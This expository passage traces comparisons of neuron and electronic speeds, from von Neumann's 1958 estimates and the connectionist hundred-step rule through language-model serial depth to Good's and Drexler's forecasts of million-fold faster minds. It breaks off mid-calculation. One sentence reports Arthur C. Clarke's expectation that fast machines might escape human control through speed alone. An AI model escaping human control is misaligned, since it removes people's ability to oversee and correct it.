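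The two sets of figures are easy to mix up. Understanding Society's blog essay *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) gives his comparison as 5 milliseconds against one microsecond, but that ratio of 5,000 belongs to the lectures of 1948 and 1949. The 1958 book also uses another neural time in its estimate of the brain's memory, where von Neumann assumed that a receptor takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, or one every 71 milliseconds. Using that interval would give a speed ratio of up to 710,000.

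Fifteen milliseconds is also much longer than the 2.2-millisecond gap between spikes that Wang and colleagues measured in fast-spiking human neurons. But in many other cortical cells the after-effects of a spike last for tens of milliseconds, so 15 milliseconds is a reasonable estimate of the time a neuron takes to return completely to normal, though not of the shortest possible gap between spikes.

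### Ten thousand times more work from the same space and power

Von Neumann next compared sizes in two ways. As in 1948, he compared the thickness of the parts that do the switching, this time including the distance between a transistor's electrodes. He also divided each system's volume by its number of elements. The brain has about 10 billion neurons in about a litre, while the best electronic assemblies of the time fitted a few thousand transistors into about 100 litres. To compare energy use, he divided the brain's 10 watts by its number of neurons.

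| | Neuron | Electronic element | Neuron's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of active part | A few × 10⁻⁵ cm | Just under 10⁻² cm (transistor) to 10⁻¹ cm (tube) | About 10³ |
| Volume per element | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per element | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

The three rows seem to agree only because von Neumann still took the cell membrane to be tens of times thicker than it is. The cube of the first row's 10³ is 10⁹, but with the correct thickness it would be far above that. The range he gave in the last row fits transistors but not vacuum tubes, which at 5 to 10 watts used 5 to 10 billion times as much power as a neuron.

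He then divided the size factor by the speed factor:

(10⁸ to 10⁹) ÷ (10⁴ to 10⁵) ≈ 10⁴

This means that neurons with the same total volume or power consumption as a set of electronic components could perform about 10,000 times as many actions in the same period. By von Neumann's figures, one watt powers a billion neurons, which can each act 67 times per second, for a total of 67 billion actions per second. The same watt powers 10 transistors, which each perform one to ten million actions per second, for a total of 10 to 100 million. The neurons therefore perform 670 to 6,700 times as many actions as the transistors, and more than 300,000 times as many as tubes that take one microsecond per action. Von Neumann's 10,000 falls between the transistor and tube results.

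The figure depends on what counts as an element. Von Neumann pointed out that if a cell responds to some combinations of its synapses and ignores others, "a count of synapses rather than of nerve cells" would be more meaningful. He thought this would multiply the number of elements, and therefore the brain's lead, by 10 to 100. With Luo's average of about 1,000 inputs per neuron, the increase would be larger. Von Neumann also allowed that some of the brain's processes might be graded and analog, but Understanding Society notes that he did not offer them as the explanation for its performance.

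The need for reliability may offset the brain's 10,000-fold advantage. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958), the mathematician Claude Shannon described von Neumann's scheme for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The scheme replaces each line with a bundle of lines, and the signal counts as "on" if nearly all the lines in the bundle are on. If the basic element makes an error once in 200 operations, reducing the error rate to one in 10²⁰ takes about 60,000 times as many elements. A machine as large and as fast as the brain would then make about one error in a hundred years. Shannon concluded only that the brain's reliability might rest on something similar. If it did, and needed anything like that many extra elements, the redundancy would use up the whole 10,000-fold advantage.

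### Parallel brains, serial machines

Von Neumann expected large, efficient natural systems to be "highly parallel" and large, efficient artificial ones to be mostly serial. He reasoned that small, slow components that use little power work best in large numbers, all operating at once, while fast components that are bulky and hot are best used in small numbers, each kept busy with one operation after another. He had already applied the argument about fast components in 1945, when he recommended that EDVAC's tubes do one thing at a time.

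Von Neumann asked how an efficient system would use such parts, and he assumed that the brain is efficient. He did not claim to have observed neurons working in parallel, or to have timed a brain and a computer on the same problem. Understanding Society goes beyond the text by reporting that he found brains faster than computers at computational problems because of their parallel structure.

Von Neumann saw the weakness in dividing the size factor by the speed factor. The resulting figure of merit is fully valid only if a thousand slow actions in parallel can always replace a thousand fast actions in sequence, and vice versa. Often parallel actions cannot replace sequential ones, because some steps need the results of earlier steps. Doing such a task in parallel may require a completely different method, if it is possible at all.

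A serial machine can usually do the work of a parallel one, but it needs more memory. Suppose one fast circuit simulates 10,000 neurons one at a time. Each neuron's new state depends on the states of the others at the start of the round, so the machine must keep all 10,000 old states until it has computed the new ones. Real neurons don't need this extra memory because they all change together. Von Neumann concluded that artificial machines would probably need more memory than natural ones.

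The CDC 6600, a supercomputer delivered in 1964, was a practical example. Its designer James Thornton described it in *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600* (Thornton, 1964). A single set of arithmetic circuits served what appeared to be ten small processors for input and output, giving each one 100 nanoseconds in every 1,000. The contents of each processor's registers, 52 bits in all, circulated in a "barrel" and reached the circuits once per round. Each processor still needed its own memory of 4,096 words.

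### Low precision and short chains of steps

In the last pages of the book, von Neumann argued that the brain must also compute using few sequential steps. Nerves send numbers by their firing rate, and at 50 to 200 pulses per second such a signal can be accurate to only two or three decimal places. Digital computers of the time worked with 10 or 12.

Computers needed that much precision, even though their input data were rarely accurate to more than three or four places, partly because small rounding errors add up. If the errors are random, N operations increase the total error by a factor of only about the square root of N. A machine that performed one operation every 20 microseconds for 48 hours would perform nearly 10 billion of them, and its errors would grow about 100,000-fold, so twelve decimal places would be more than enough.

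The greater danger is that later steps magnify earlier errors. Von Neumann calculated that if each step enlarges an existing error by just 5 percent, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold. Twelve-place accuracy then shrinks to three-place accuracy. The same assumption gives a very short limit for a system that starts with an error of one percent:

0.01 × 1.05⁹⁵ ≈ 1

After about 95 steps the error is as large as the number. Starting from three decimal places would raise the limit to about 140 steps. Von Neumann did not make this calculation for the brain, and his 5 percent was only an illustration. Still, the calculation shows why a long chain of imprecise steps worried him. He wrote that no known computing machine could work reliably at such low precision. Since the brain does, he inferred that its calculations involve far fewer successive steps than a computer's.

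Von Neumann offered the retina as direct evidence. It reorganises the image considerably before sending it to the brain, and he counted only three successive synapses in this process. His count was about right, since the most direct route from a light receptor to the optic nerve crosses two synapses and side routes through other cells add more. The retina is therefore good evidence that a few steps can accomplish a lot. But most of the cells along the way signal with graded voltages instead of pulses, so it is poor evidence about the limits of counting pulses. It is also only the first stage of vision, and provides little evidence about the depth of slower kinds of thought.

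People can carry out long chains of reasoning, such as the dozens of dependent steps in a long division, without accumulated errors ruining the answer. Von Neumann explained this by suggesting that conscious mathematics may be a "secondary language". Turing had shown that one computer can imitate another by translating the second machine's instructions into its own, and von Neumann thought the brain may run mathematics in a similar way, on top of a primary language with a quite different structure. On this view, the limit on depth applies to the underlying neural process, and a person can still reason for hours by storing results and starting again from them.

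The inference from low precision to small depth has other gaps. Averaging over 10,000 neurons with independent errors of one percent reduces the error to a hundredth of a percent. Von Neumann also suggested that relations between pulses in different fibres might carry information. Finally, errors stop growing if some steps restore the signal to a standard level. Computers do this constantly, and a neuron's threshold may have the same effect.

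Present-day AI systems contradict von Neumann's statement that no machine can work at two or three decimal places. Engineers often run language models with 8-bit numbers, which distinguish 256 levels, or about 2.4 decimal places. The largest models pass these numbers through about a hundred layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. The chips usually keep running totals at higher precision, and the layers rescale the values, so errors do not grow as they would in his example. Low precision therefore doesn't rule out computations at least several hundred steps deep.

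Shannon gave a different reason for the contrast in depth. Computers of the 1950s might perform 10 million or more elementary operations in sequence, partly because they solved certain problems by what he called a "somewhat artificial and serial method". The brain mostly faces problems that do not require long sequential calculations. Some of the difference therefore came from the work people gave to computers rather than from the speed or precision of neurons.

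Von Neumann did not use reaction times in this argument. Others later reasoned that a person who responds within a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps, although the forewords to the 2000 and 2012 editions credit von Neumann with a similar idea.

### No prediction of faster minds

Von Neumann listed size and speed among the "more superficial" differences between brains and computers, and gave the figures mainly to lead up to the differences in organisation that interested him more. He never inferred from the speed ratio in the book that a machine would think faster than a person.

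By von Neumann's figures, ten billion neurons each acting once every 15 milliseconds perform about 670 billion actions per second. He wrote that a large computer had between 3,000 and 30,000 active elements. At a tenth of a microsecond per action, 30,000 elements perform 300 billion actions per second, nearly half the brain's total. At one microsecond per action, 3,000 elements perform 3 billion, about 1/200 of the brain's total. Someone who treated the total number of actions as a measure of thought could have used the higher estimate to claim in 1956 that computers were close to human level.

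Von Neumann had several reasons not to convert a ratio of component speeds into a ratio of thinking speeds. Counting synapses would have put the brain further ahead, and he knew that a serial machine would need far more memory to do a parallel system's work. He also believed that nobody yet understood the brain's internal language. Without knowing which operations a mind requires, or how many must happen in sequence, he had no way to make the conversion.

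### Switches and clocks since 1958

Von Neumann expected that "before another decade passes", switches would need only 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ seconds (10 to 1 nanoseconds) for an elementary logical action.

He was right, and single transistors reached the predicted speed early. Seymour Cray, the architect of the CDC 6600, wanted a transistor that switched in under 3 nanoseconds and could withstand the heat from hundreds of thousands of others packed around it. According to the Computer History Museum's *1961*, he gave Fairchild Semiconductor a $500,000 contract to develop one in silicon. Fairchild met the specification by adding gold impurities and growing the silicon in a new way, and introduced the transistor in July 1961.

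Logic gates are the better test, because von Neumann's forecast was about logical actions. In 1962 Motorola brought out its first family of fast integrated circuits, which combine several transistors on one piece of silicon. Mark Smotherman gives their delay as 8 nanoseconds per gate. By 1968 Motorola had reached one nanosecond, according to *Emitter coupled logic*, an encyclopedia article on this type of circuit. That was slightly late for the fast end of the forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 contained 250,000 packages of gates that switched in under a nanosecond.

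Whole machines were much slower than their parts. Although the CDC 6600 had Cray's new transistors, its basic cycle lasted 100 nanoseconds. Integer addition took three cycles and multiplication took ten, or one microsecond. The table shows von Neumann's recovery time of 15 milliseconds divided by each of these times and by the cycle times of two later Intel processors.

| Year | Component or machine | Time | Speed ratio |
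|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Tube or transistor in a large computer | 0.1–1 µs | 15,000–150,000 |
| 1961 | Fairchild's silicon transistor | Under 3 ns | Over 5 million |
| 1962 | Motorola gate | 8 ns | 1.9 million |
| 1964 | CDC 6600, one cycle | 100 ns | 150,000 |
| 1968 | Motorola gate | 1 ns | 15 million |
| 2004 | Intel desktop processor, one cycle | About 0.25 ns | About 60 million |
| 2024 | Intel desktop processor, one cycle | 0.16 ns | 93 million |

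The clock cycle became about 400 times shorter between 1964 and 2004, but only about a third shorter in the next twenty years. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the slowdown to power consumption, which is proportional to a chip's clock rate multiplied by the square of its voltage. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough, a faster clock produced more heat than an ordinary computer can get rid of. The performance of a single processor had been growing about 100-fold per decade, but the council expected it only to double each decade from then on.

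The 2024 figure comes from Intel (2024), which announced a 6.2-gigahertz desktop processor as a record. Von Neumann's speed ratio is now about a thousand times larger than when he calculated it, but nearly all of that growth came before 2004.

### What became of the size and energy advantage

The neuron's advantage in size, which von Neumann put at a factor of up to a billion, disappeared with integrated circuits. Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* compares two Intel processors with clock rates near 4 gigahertz, one from 2004 with about 125 million transistors and one from 2014 with about 1.4 billion. The later chip has an area of less than two square centimetres and is under a millimetre thick. Each transistor therefore takes up about 10⁻¹⁰ cubic centimetres, a thousandth of von Neumann's figure for a neuron.

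However, von Neumann measured the volume of whole assemblies, and a fair comparison should do the same. If the processor needs a cooler of about one litre, the volume per transistor rises to 7 × 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres, which is several times that of a neuron but roughly comparable. Heat limits density in both cases, because hot components need more space between them than cool ones.

The power figures have changed almost as much. The 2004 processor was rated at 115 watts, or about 0.9 microwatts per transistor, and the 2014 one at 88 watts, or about 0.06 microwatts. That is more than a million times less than the 0.1 watts of a transistor in 1956. A neuron at von Neumann's 10⁻⁹ watts still uses about 60 times less power than a transistor in the 2014 chip, but the chip's clock ticks 60 million times in one recovery period. By his own method, the result is

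60,000,000 ÷ 60 = 1,000,000

in favour of the chip. The real lead is smaller, because most transistors do not switch at every tick. If only one in a hundred did, the chip would be ahead by 10,000, which is exactly the lead that von Neumann gave to neurons.

His other suggestion, to count synapses, gives a much closer result. If the brain uses 20 watts and its 86 billion neurons each have 1,000 inputs and fire once per second, its synapses handle 86 trillion pulses per second, at about 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. The nearest equivalent on a chip is multiplying an input by a connection strength and adding the result to a total, which counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about a thousand trillion operations per second at 700 watts, so the two operations together use about 1.4 picojoules, six times the brain's figure.

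That gap is too small to settle whether the brain or the chip is more efficient. Estimates of the average firing rate and of the number of synapses each vary several-fold, the H100's rating is a peak that real programs seldom reach, and newer chips use less energy, especially at low precision. No one knows how closely a multiplication and an addition match what a synapse does. But the brain's advantage, which von Neumann calculated in 1956 as several powers of ten, has shrunk to about a factor of ten, even when the count favours the brain.

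### Computers become parallel

Von Neumann expected artificial machines to be mostly serial. Ordinary computers stayed that way for about half a century, but the fastest machines turned to parallel operation much sooner. Thornton recalled that in 1960 the designers of the 6600 saw two main routes to an advanced computer, faster circuits and parallel operation, and took both. The 6600's central processor had ten separate units, including two for multiplication, that could work on different instructions at the same time.

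After 2004, power limits also pushed the whole industry toward using more processing cores at lower clock rates. A core's power consumption is proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage. If a core runs at half the clock rate, it can also work at a lower voltage, say 80 percent of the original, and its power falls to 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 of what it was. Two such cores can perform as many operations per second as the original core for 64 percent of the power. One Intel workstation processor, listed in the company's *Performance Index* for January 2026, has 86 cores and a power rating of 350 watts. A single core can reach 4.8 gigahertz, but the chip's base rate is 2.0 gigahertz.

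These designs follow von Neumann's reasoning but contradict his prediction. He expected serial machines because electronic components were large, hot and few. Since then, the number of switching elements in a computer has grown far more than their speed. The 2014 processor has nearly 50,000 times as many as the largest machine he described, while its clock is at most a few thousand times faster than his components. With billions of cheap elements and a limited supply of power, engineers have the same reason to build parallel machines that he attributed to nature.

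Von Neumann's warning that serial and parallel work are not always interchangeable has held up best. In 2011 the National Research Council reported that programmers could make good use of two or even four cores by running separate tasks on them, but had mostly failed to divide single tasks among many cores. It called converting highly sequential methods to parallel ones "exceedingly difficult in general". Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, suit parallel chips unusually well because most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other. Extra processors can speed up the work within each layer, but the layers still have to run in order.

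## The hundred-step rule and the case for parallel processing

In 1958 von Neumann inferred from the low precision of nerve signals that the brain computes in few successive steps, citing the retina as an example. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, reached a similar conclusion from reaction times. They divided the time a person needs to recognise something by the time a neuron needs to act, and got only about a hundred successive steps. This "hundred-step rule" became a standard argument that the brain works in parallel.

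### The premises and the division

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, gave a compact version. Neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows

500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds = 100 steps

The best AI programs for these tasks were much less general than people, and still needed millions of steps.

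Other versions of the rule use different numbers. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, put human reactions at a few hundred milliseconds, while some later accounts used one second for the task and 10 milliseconds or more for the neuron. The table combines low and high values for the task time and the time per step. The shortest time per step is the average delay between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's, and the longest is a typical membrane time constant.

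| Time per step | Task takes 150 ms | Task takes 500 ms | Task takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 ms | 107 | 357 | 714 |
| 5 ms | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 ms | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| 30 ms | 5 | 17 | 33 |

The "hundred" could therefore be anything from 5 to about 700. The true figure for quick tasks is probably in the lower part of that range, because reaction time also includes the eye's response to light and the movement of the muscles. But even 700 steps is less than a thousandth of a million, so the argument doesn't depend on precise numbers.

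Feldman drew a second limit from the same timings. He estimated that a neuron firing 100 times per second can send about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. Sending those bits as a spike count would take up to 0.3 seconds, most of the reaction time. If the brain takes a hundred steps in half a second, each neuron can contribute little more than one spike, or none, to each step. Feldman and colleagues concluded that neurons cannot pass complex structures to one another, and the important information must lie in the connections between them. Models of this type are therefore called "connectionist".

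### From slow neurons to connectionist networks

Feldman was arguing against a popular picture of the mind as a program, in which a central interpreter fetches instructions and data from a passive memory and carries out the instructions in order. Many researchers thought they could study the program without knowing anything about neurons. Feldman replied that an interpreter made of neurons would be "too slow by many orders of magnitude".

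In *The Architecture of Mind*, the psychologist David Rumelhart applied the same limit to perception, memory retrieval and understanding sentences, each of which takes about a second. He looked for explanations that need no more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence. He granted that an engineer could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but said it would be too slow for all but the simplest of these processes.

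Connectionists proposed networks of simple units instead. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some connections more weight than others, and sends the result to its neighbours. For example, Feldman and colleagues used 26 units and 138 links to model the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two corners can appear nearer to the viewer. Some units stand for the orientation of a corner, others for which of the two corners is closer, and two for the cube as a whole. Units that belong to the same interpretation excite each other, and conflicting units inhibit each other. If one interpretation gains a slight advantage, its units strengthen one another until the network settles on it.

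All the units update together, so the number of steps is the number of updates until the network settles. A program that processed the 138 links one at a time would exceed a hundred steps before finishing one update.

Parallel hardware can save steps only if there is enough of it. Feldman pointed out that, with a million fibres from each eye, a separate unit for every pair of points would require a trillion units, ten times the 100 billion neurons he assumed. The argument depends on this limit, because a network of unlimited size could replace a long calculation with a giant table of stored answers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this point about circuits in general in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

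### The reply from defenders of symbolic models

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended what they called the classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured, sentence-like symbols. Their *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) accepted the timings but denied that these were evidence against this view. They argued that the speed of a process depends on how a brain or machine implements it, so the hundred-step rule excludes only the "absurd" hypothesis that brains implement the mind in the same way as electronic computers implement programs.

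They used the VAX, a common computer of the time, to illustrate that a machine can be serial in its programs but massively parallel in its electrical activity. Most VAX programs ran one instruction after another, yet each memory access sent pulses through a large part of the machine's memory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that the spike was the right unit of time. Chemical processes in a neuron's dendrites run at many speeds, and some might matter for learning and memory. They said the rule "excludes nothing". Finally, they noted that symbolic programs can themselves run in parallel, and cited the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

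This last reply reveals a weakness in the connectionist case. The "millions of steps" of an AI program include all its operations, while the hundred-step rule limits only how many can happen one after another. These numbers can differ greatly, since a tree of adders needs about a million additions to sum a million numbers but finishes in 20 rounds. The comparison also treats a computer instruction as equal to a neural step, although a conventional computer needs about 2,000 instructions to imitate one step of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, because it has to multiply and add for each input. Imitating one simultaneous step of 500 such neurons takes about a million instructions. A program that takes millions of instructions could therefore fit into a hundred neural steps, depending on how many of its operations have to wait for earlier ones.

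The rule does exclude some methods, however. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) gave the example of adding two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, but most people can give the answer in under a second, so they cannot be using this method, whatever their neurons are like. Chater and Oaksford allowed that fast processes inside neurons might raise the limit by a factor of 10 or 100. But even a limit of 10,000 steps would rule out many methods, so they thought defenders of symbolic models should show that their programs could meet the limit in practice.

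To do this, a symbolic theorist has to say how much counts as one step. Teaching notes from the University of Hong Kong illustrate this with a "print" button. Pressing it is one step for the user, but the computer then prints the document letter by letter. Similarly, applying one mental rule might take a neural circuit several steps.

Allen Newell, a founder of AI and a leading advocate of symbolic models, took these timings seriously. According to Middlesex University's *Newell's layers*, his scheme puts neurons at about 10 milliseconds and psychological behaviour at about one second, a ratio of 100. He went on to build Soar, a rule-based model of the mind. If applying one rule takes ten neural steps, or 100 milliseconds, a one-second task has room for ten rules in a row. Soar keeps its chains short by comparing all its rules with the current situation at once. Newell's work supports Fodor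 and Pylyshyn on the main point, since someone can accept the hundred-step rule and still believe in symbols. It also supports Chater and Oaksford, because the timing of neurons shaped his symbolic theory.

### How many steps recognition takes

Later experiments suggest that people can recognize what is in a picture in far fewer than a hundred steps. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. Scalp electrodes recorded different responses to pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. A visual signal passes through roughly ten stages of neurons on its way from the eye to the areas that respond to whole objects. That leaves about 15 milliseconds per stage, enough for most neurons to fire only once or twice before the next stage has to respond.

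*Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony* describes a program that simulates large numbers of simplified neurons, each with a threshold and a membrane time constant. In early tests, the simulated networks could do sophisticated visual processing even when each neuron could fire only one spike. This result is consistent with a step count near ten, and it suggests that the relative timing of spikes can carry information that a count of spikes would miss. Feldman, however, had thought the nervous system too noisy for delicate timing codes.

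Computer models of vision support the same conclusion. O'Reilly, in *Recurrent processing during object recognition*, notes that models in which signals run mainly from the image towards the answer can solve reasonably difficult recognition problems. But the brain also has many connections running backwards, which have time to act during the next 200 to 300 milliseconds, when a person can take a fuller look at a crowded scene. About ten steps may be enough for a first impression, but a more careful look may well use several times as many.

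Longer thought has room for far more steps. At 5 milliseconds per step, a minute contains 12,000 steps and an hour 720,000, so a procedure with a million steps would take 83 minutes. Feldman applied the rule only to simple behaviours, and Rumelhart to processes lasting about a second. The rule is therefore no evidence against a slow, step-by-step method for proving a theorem or planning a journey.

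### Layers in artificial networks

Artificial networks have since confirmed Feldman and Ballard's claim that tasks such as recognising pictures don't need a long chain of successive steps. AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin in 2012, has eight layers of adjustable connections, and the network behind the winning entry in 2015 has 152. These results don't prove that the brain uses the same methods.

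For language models, the number of steps depends heavily on how a step is defined. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, but each does more than a layer of neurons. In the worked example in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), each layer computes six weighted sums in sequence, and a neuron computes roughly one weighted sum per step. The model therefore computes 26 × 6 = 156 weighted sums in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.

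Researchers can also break the sums down into operations on two numbers at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count multiplying and adding separately, while Sheffield and colleagues count the two together as one operation. The last column shows the same counts for a hundred steps by neurons with 1,000 inputs each.

| Unit of counting | Gemma 3 1B, one token | 100 neural steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 156 | 100 |
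| Two-number operations, Sheffield and colleagues | About 1,900 | About 1,000 |
| Two-number operations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | At most 4,490 | About 1,200 |

By any of these measures, one pass through the model is deeper than a hundred neural steps, but less than four times as deep. Larger models are deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the limit for Gemma 3 27B at 11,662 operations, nearly ten times the figure for a hundred neural steps.

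A single pass is a poor measure of what a reasoning model can do, because such a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the passes form a chain. If Gemma 3 1B wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the signal could go through 26,000 layers in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of a single pass has grown only slowly in openly available models, and that developers have added serial depth mainly by having models write longer reasoning.

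There are theoretical reasons to expect that some problems need many sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to certain planning problems that, on widely held assumptions, no network of manageable size can solve in a few steps. If the assumptions are right, adding neurons or processors would not remove the need for more steps on large problems of this kind, so a person has to think for longer and a language model has to write more.

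The hundred-step rule limits the form of a computation, and Feldman and Rumelhart did not use it to forecast how fast machines would think. Both knew that electronic components were about a million times faster than neurons. Feldman and colleagues saw wiring as a more serious problem than speed in building a neural network in hardware. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, but a component on a conventional chip rarely drove even six. A speed forecast would also require the time a real machine takes for each step, and on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most neural networks, one layer takes far longer than one clock cycle.

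## Drexler's estimate of a mind a million times faster, 1986

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler used the slowness of neurons to predict how fast an artificial brain could think. The book is mainly about machines that would build objects atom by atom. In the fifth chapter, "Thinking Machines", he argued that such machines could assemble an electronic copy of a brain, and that the copy would think about a million times faster than a person. He described a version the size of a coffee mug, with its power cables and water pipes.

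### Good's million

The figure of a million was already in use. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, used it in three papers and drew a different conclusion each time.

The first was a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good was considering the objection that the human cortex has too many neurons for anyone to imitate. He replied that electronic units might be more reliable than neurons and "perhaps a million times as fast in ten years time", as well as small and cheap. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he used the ratio to lower a price. He had estimated the cost of an intelligent machine from the cortex's 10 billion neurons, and then added that he might have set it too high, because future components would be a million times as fast. Taken literally,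 this means

10,000,000,000 neurons ÷ 1,000,000 = 10,000 components

with each component playing the parts of a million neurons in turn. Such a machine would be cheap, but it would think no faster than a person. A speed advantage can save components or it can save time, and whatever goes to one is not available for the other.

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design even better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, a speed advantage over the brain of "say a million". But because the brain does so much in parallel, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. Von Neumann had also weighed speed against the number of components, but he expected machines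 to stay mostly serial. Good thought a serial design might still be possible, since a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain.

Good came close to Drexler's inference. He assumed that an element of conscious thought consists of a large group of neurons staying active together for about half a second, and remarked in passing that the time could be different in a machine. Dividing that time by his own factor of a million would have given half a microsecond per thought, but he did not do the division. He expected the intelligence explosion to come from machines improving the design of machines, not from fast components.

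The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), expected machines to become "incomparably faster" than their builders. He thought that even machines less intelligent than people might escape human control through speed alone. Clarke reached the same conclusion as Drexler, but as a general expectation rather than a calculation from the speed of neurons.

### Two ratios, and why the smaller one governs

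Drexler compared the switching and signal speeds of brains and electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches of the 1980s responded in about 10 picoseconds, a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light. Because a switch cannot act on a signal before it arrives, he used the smaller ratio, a million, as his estimate for the whole device.

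How much the smaller gain matters depends on how a brain divides its time between the two stages. If a fraction p goes on travel and the rest on switching, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (p / 10⁶ + (1 − p) / 10⁸)

| Share of the brain's time spent on travel | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 million |
| 50 percent | 2 million |
| 10 percent | 9 million |
| 1 percent | 50 million |

Drexler's million is therefore the lowest answer that his two ratios allow. It is also low because few fibres in the brain conduct at close to 100 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, which is within the range that van Blooijs and colleagues measured on long connections, the gain in travel speed is 20 million-fold.

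Drexler's figure for electronic signals is less secure. Signals in an ordinary copper cable travel at half to two-thirds of the speed of light, faster than he assumed, but a very thin wire has to charge up through its own resistance, which takes a time proportional to the square of its length. For a copper wire 20 nanometres wide and 40 high, the delay is very roughly 10 nanoseconds over a millimetre and a microsecond over a centimetre. The average speed over the centimetre is therefore about 10,000 metres per second, only a hundred times faster than the fastest nerve. Chip designers avoid the problem by placing amplifiers along the wire, so that the delay rises only in proportion to length. Signals then move at roughly 10 million metres per second, two million times faster than in a typical long brain fibre. Drexler's ratio of a million still holds, but only because he assumed such a high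 speed for nerves.

He also made a bolder claim, of more than ten million. Wires and switches built atom by atom would be thinner than nerve fibres and synapses, so he thought that a structure like the brain would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. Shrinking it to one makes every path about 10.6 times shorter, and

1,000,000 × 10.6 ≈ 11 million

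At that size, each of 86 trillion synapses (1,000 for each of 86 billion neurons) would get a cube about 230 nanometres wide, with room for around a billion atoms, which looks sufficient. But the wires would have to be extremely thin, so this version depends much more on amplifiers than the larger one does.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Faster signals produce faster thought only if the device goes through the same steps as a brain. Drexler assumed that if engineers copied the brain's structure closely enough, the copy would think as the brain does, even if nobody understood how. This avoids the hundred-step problem, because nobody has to know how many successive steps a thought requires if the copy takes exactly as many as the original.

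Good had made the same logical point in 1959, when he wrote that it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. But he then listed fifteen properties of the brain, including its vast number of neurons, its layered cortex and its sensitivity to drugs, and asked how much each one mattered. Someone copying a brain faces that question as much as someone writing a program. Copying every molecule would be safe but hopelessly laborious, and leaving something out requires knowing that the brain would function without it.

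Drexler admitted that a synapse is more than a switch. It changes its response by changing its structure, and synapses form and disappear over time. These changes are a large part of learning. He proposed giving each electronic switch its own tiny mechanical computer, along with molecular machinery that would rebuild the switch as the computer directed.

This machinery must also run a million times faster than normal, so a synaptic change that takes a second has to happen in a microsecond, and an hour's growth has to fit into 3.6 milliseconds. A mechanical computer taking a billion steps per second could take 1,000 steps in that microsecond, which is probably enough for the synaptic change. Growth is harder to speed up. Elsewhere in the book, Drexler assumed that a molecular assembler places about a million atoms per second, so it could place 3,600 in 3.6 milliseconds. That might be enough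 to adjust a switch, but a new copper wire 10 micrometres long and 3 nanometres thick contains about 6 million atoms. One assembler would need six seconds to build it, equivalent to 70 days at normal speed. The device would think a million times faster than a person, but its speedup in growing new connections would be much smaller unless many assemblers worked together or the builders put in spare wires beforehand.

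Ordinary electronics can do part of this more easily. Artificial neural networks store the strength of a connection as a number in memory, and a chip can rewrite the number in nanoseconds without rearranging atoms. Fast learning therefore does not require Drexler's mechanical computers and assemblers, though his particular design does.

Copying a brain also requires mapping the original. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map does not by itself show how strong each connection is or the rules by which it changes.

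### A year of engineering every ten seconds

To show what a millionfold gain would mean, Drexler imagined a block of sapphire about the size of a coffee mug, with circuit-lined cooling channels running through it. Cables supply 15 megawatts of electricity, and three tons of water per minute carry the heat away. Every ten seconds the block does as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

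The power is simply a brain's consumption multiplied by the gain in speed:

15 watts × 1,000,000 = 15 megawatts

Fifteen watts is a little low, since the usual modern figure is about 20, which would give 20 megawatts.

Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules. Three metric tons per minute is 50 kilograms per second, so the water warms by

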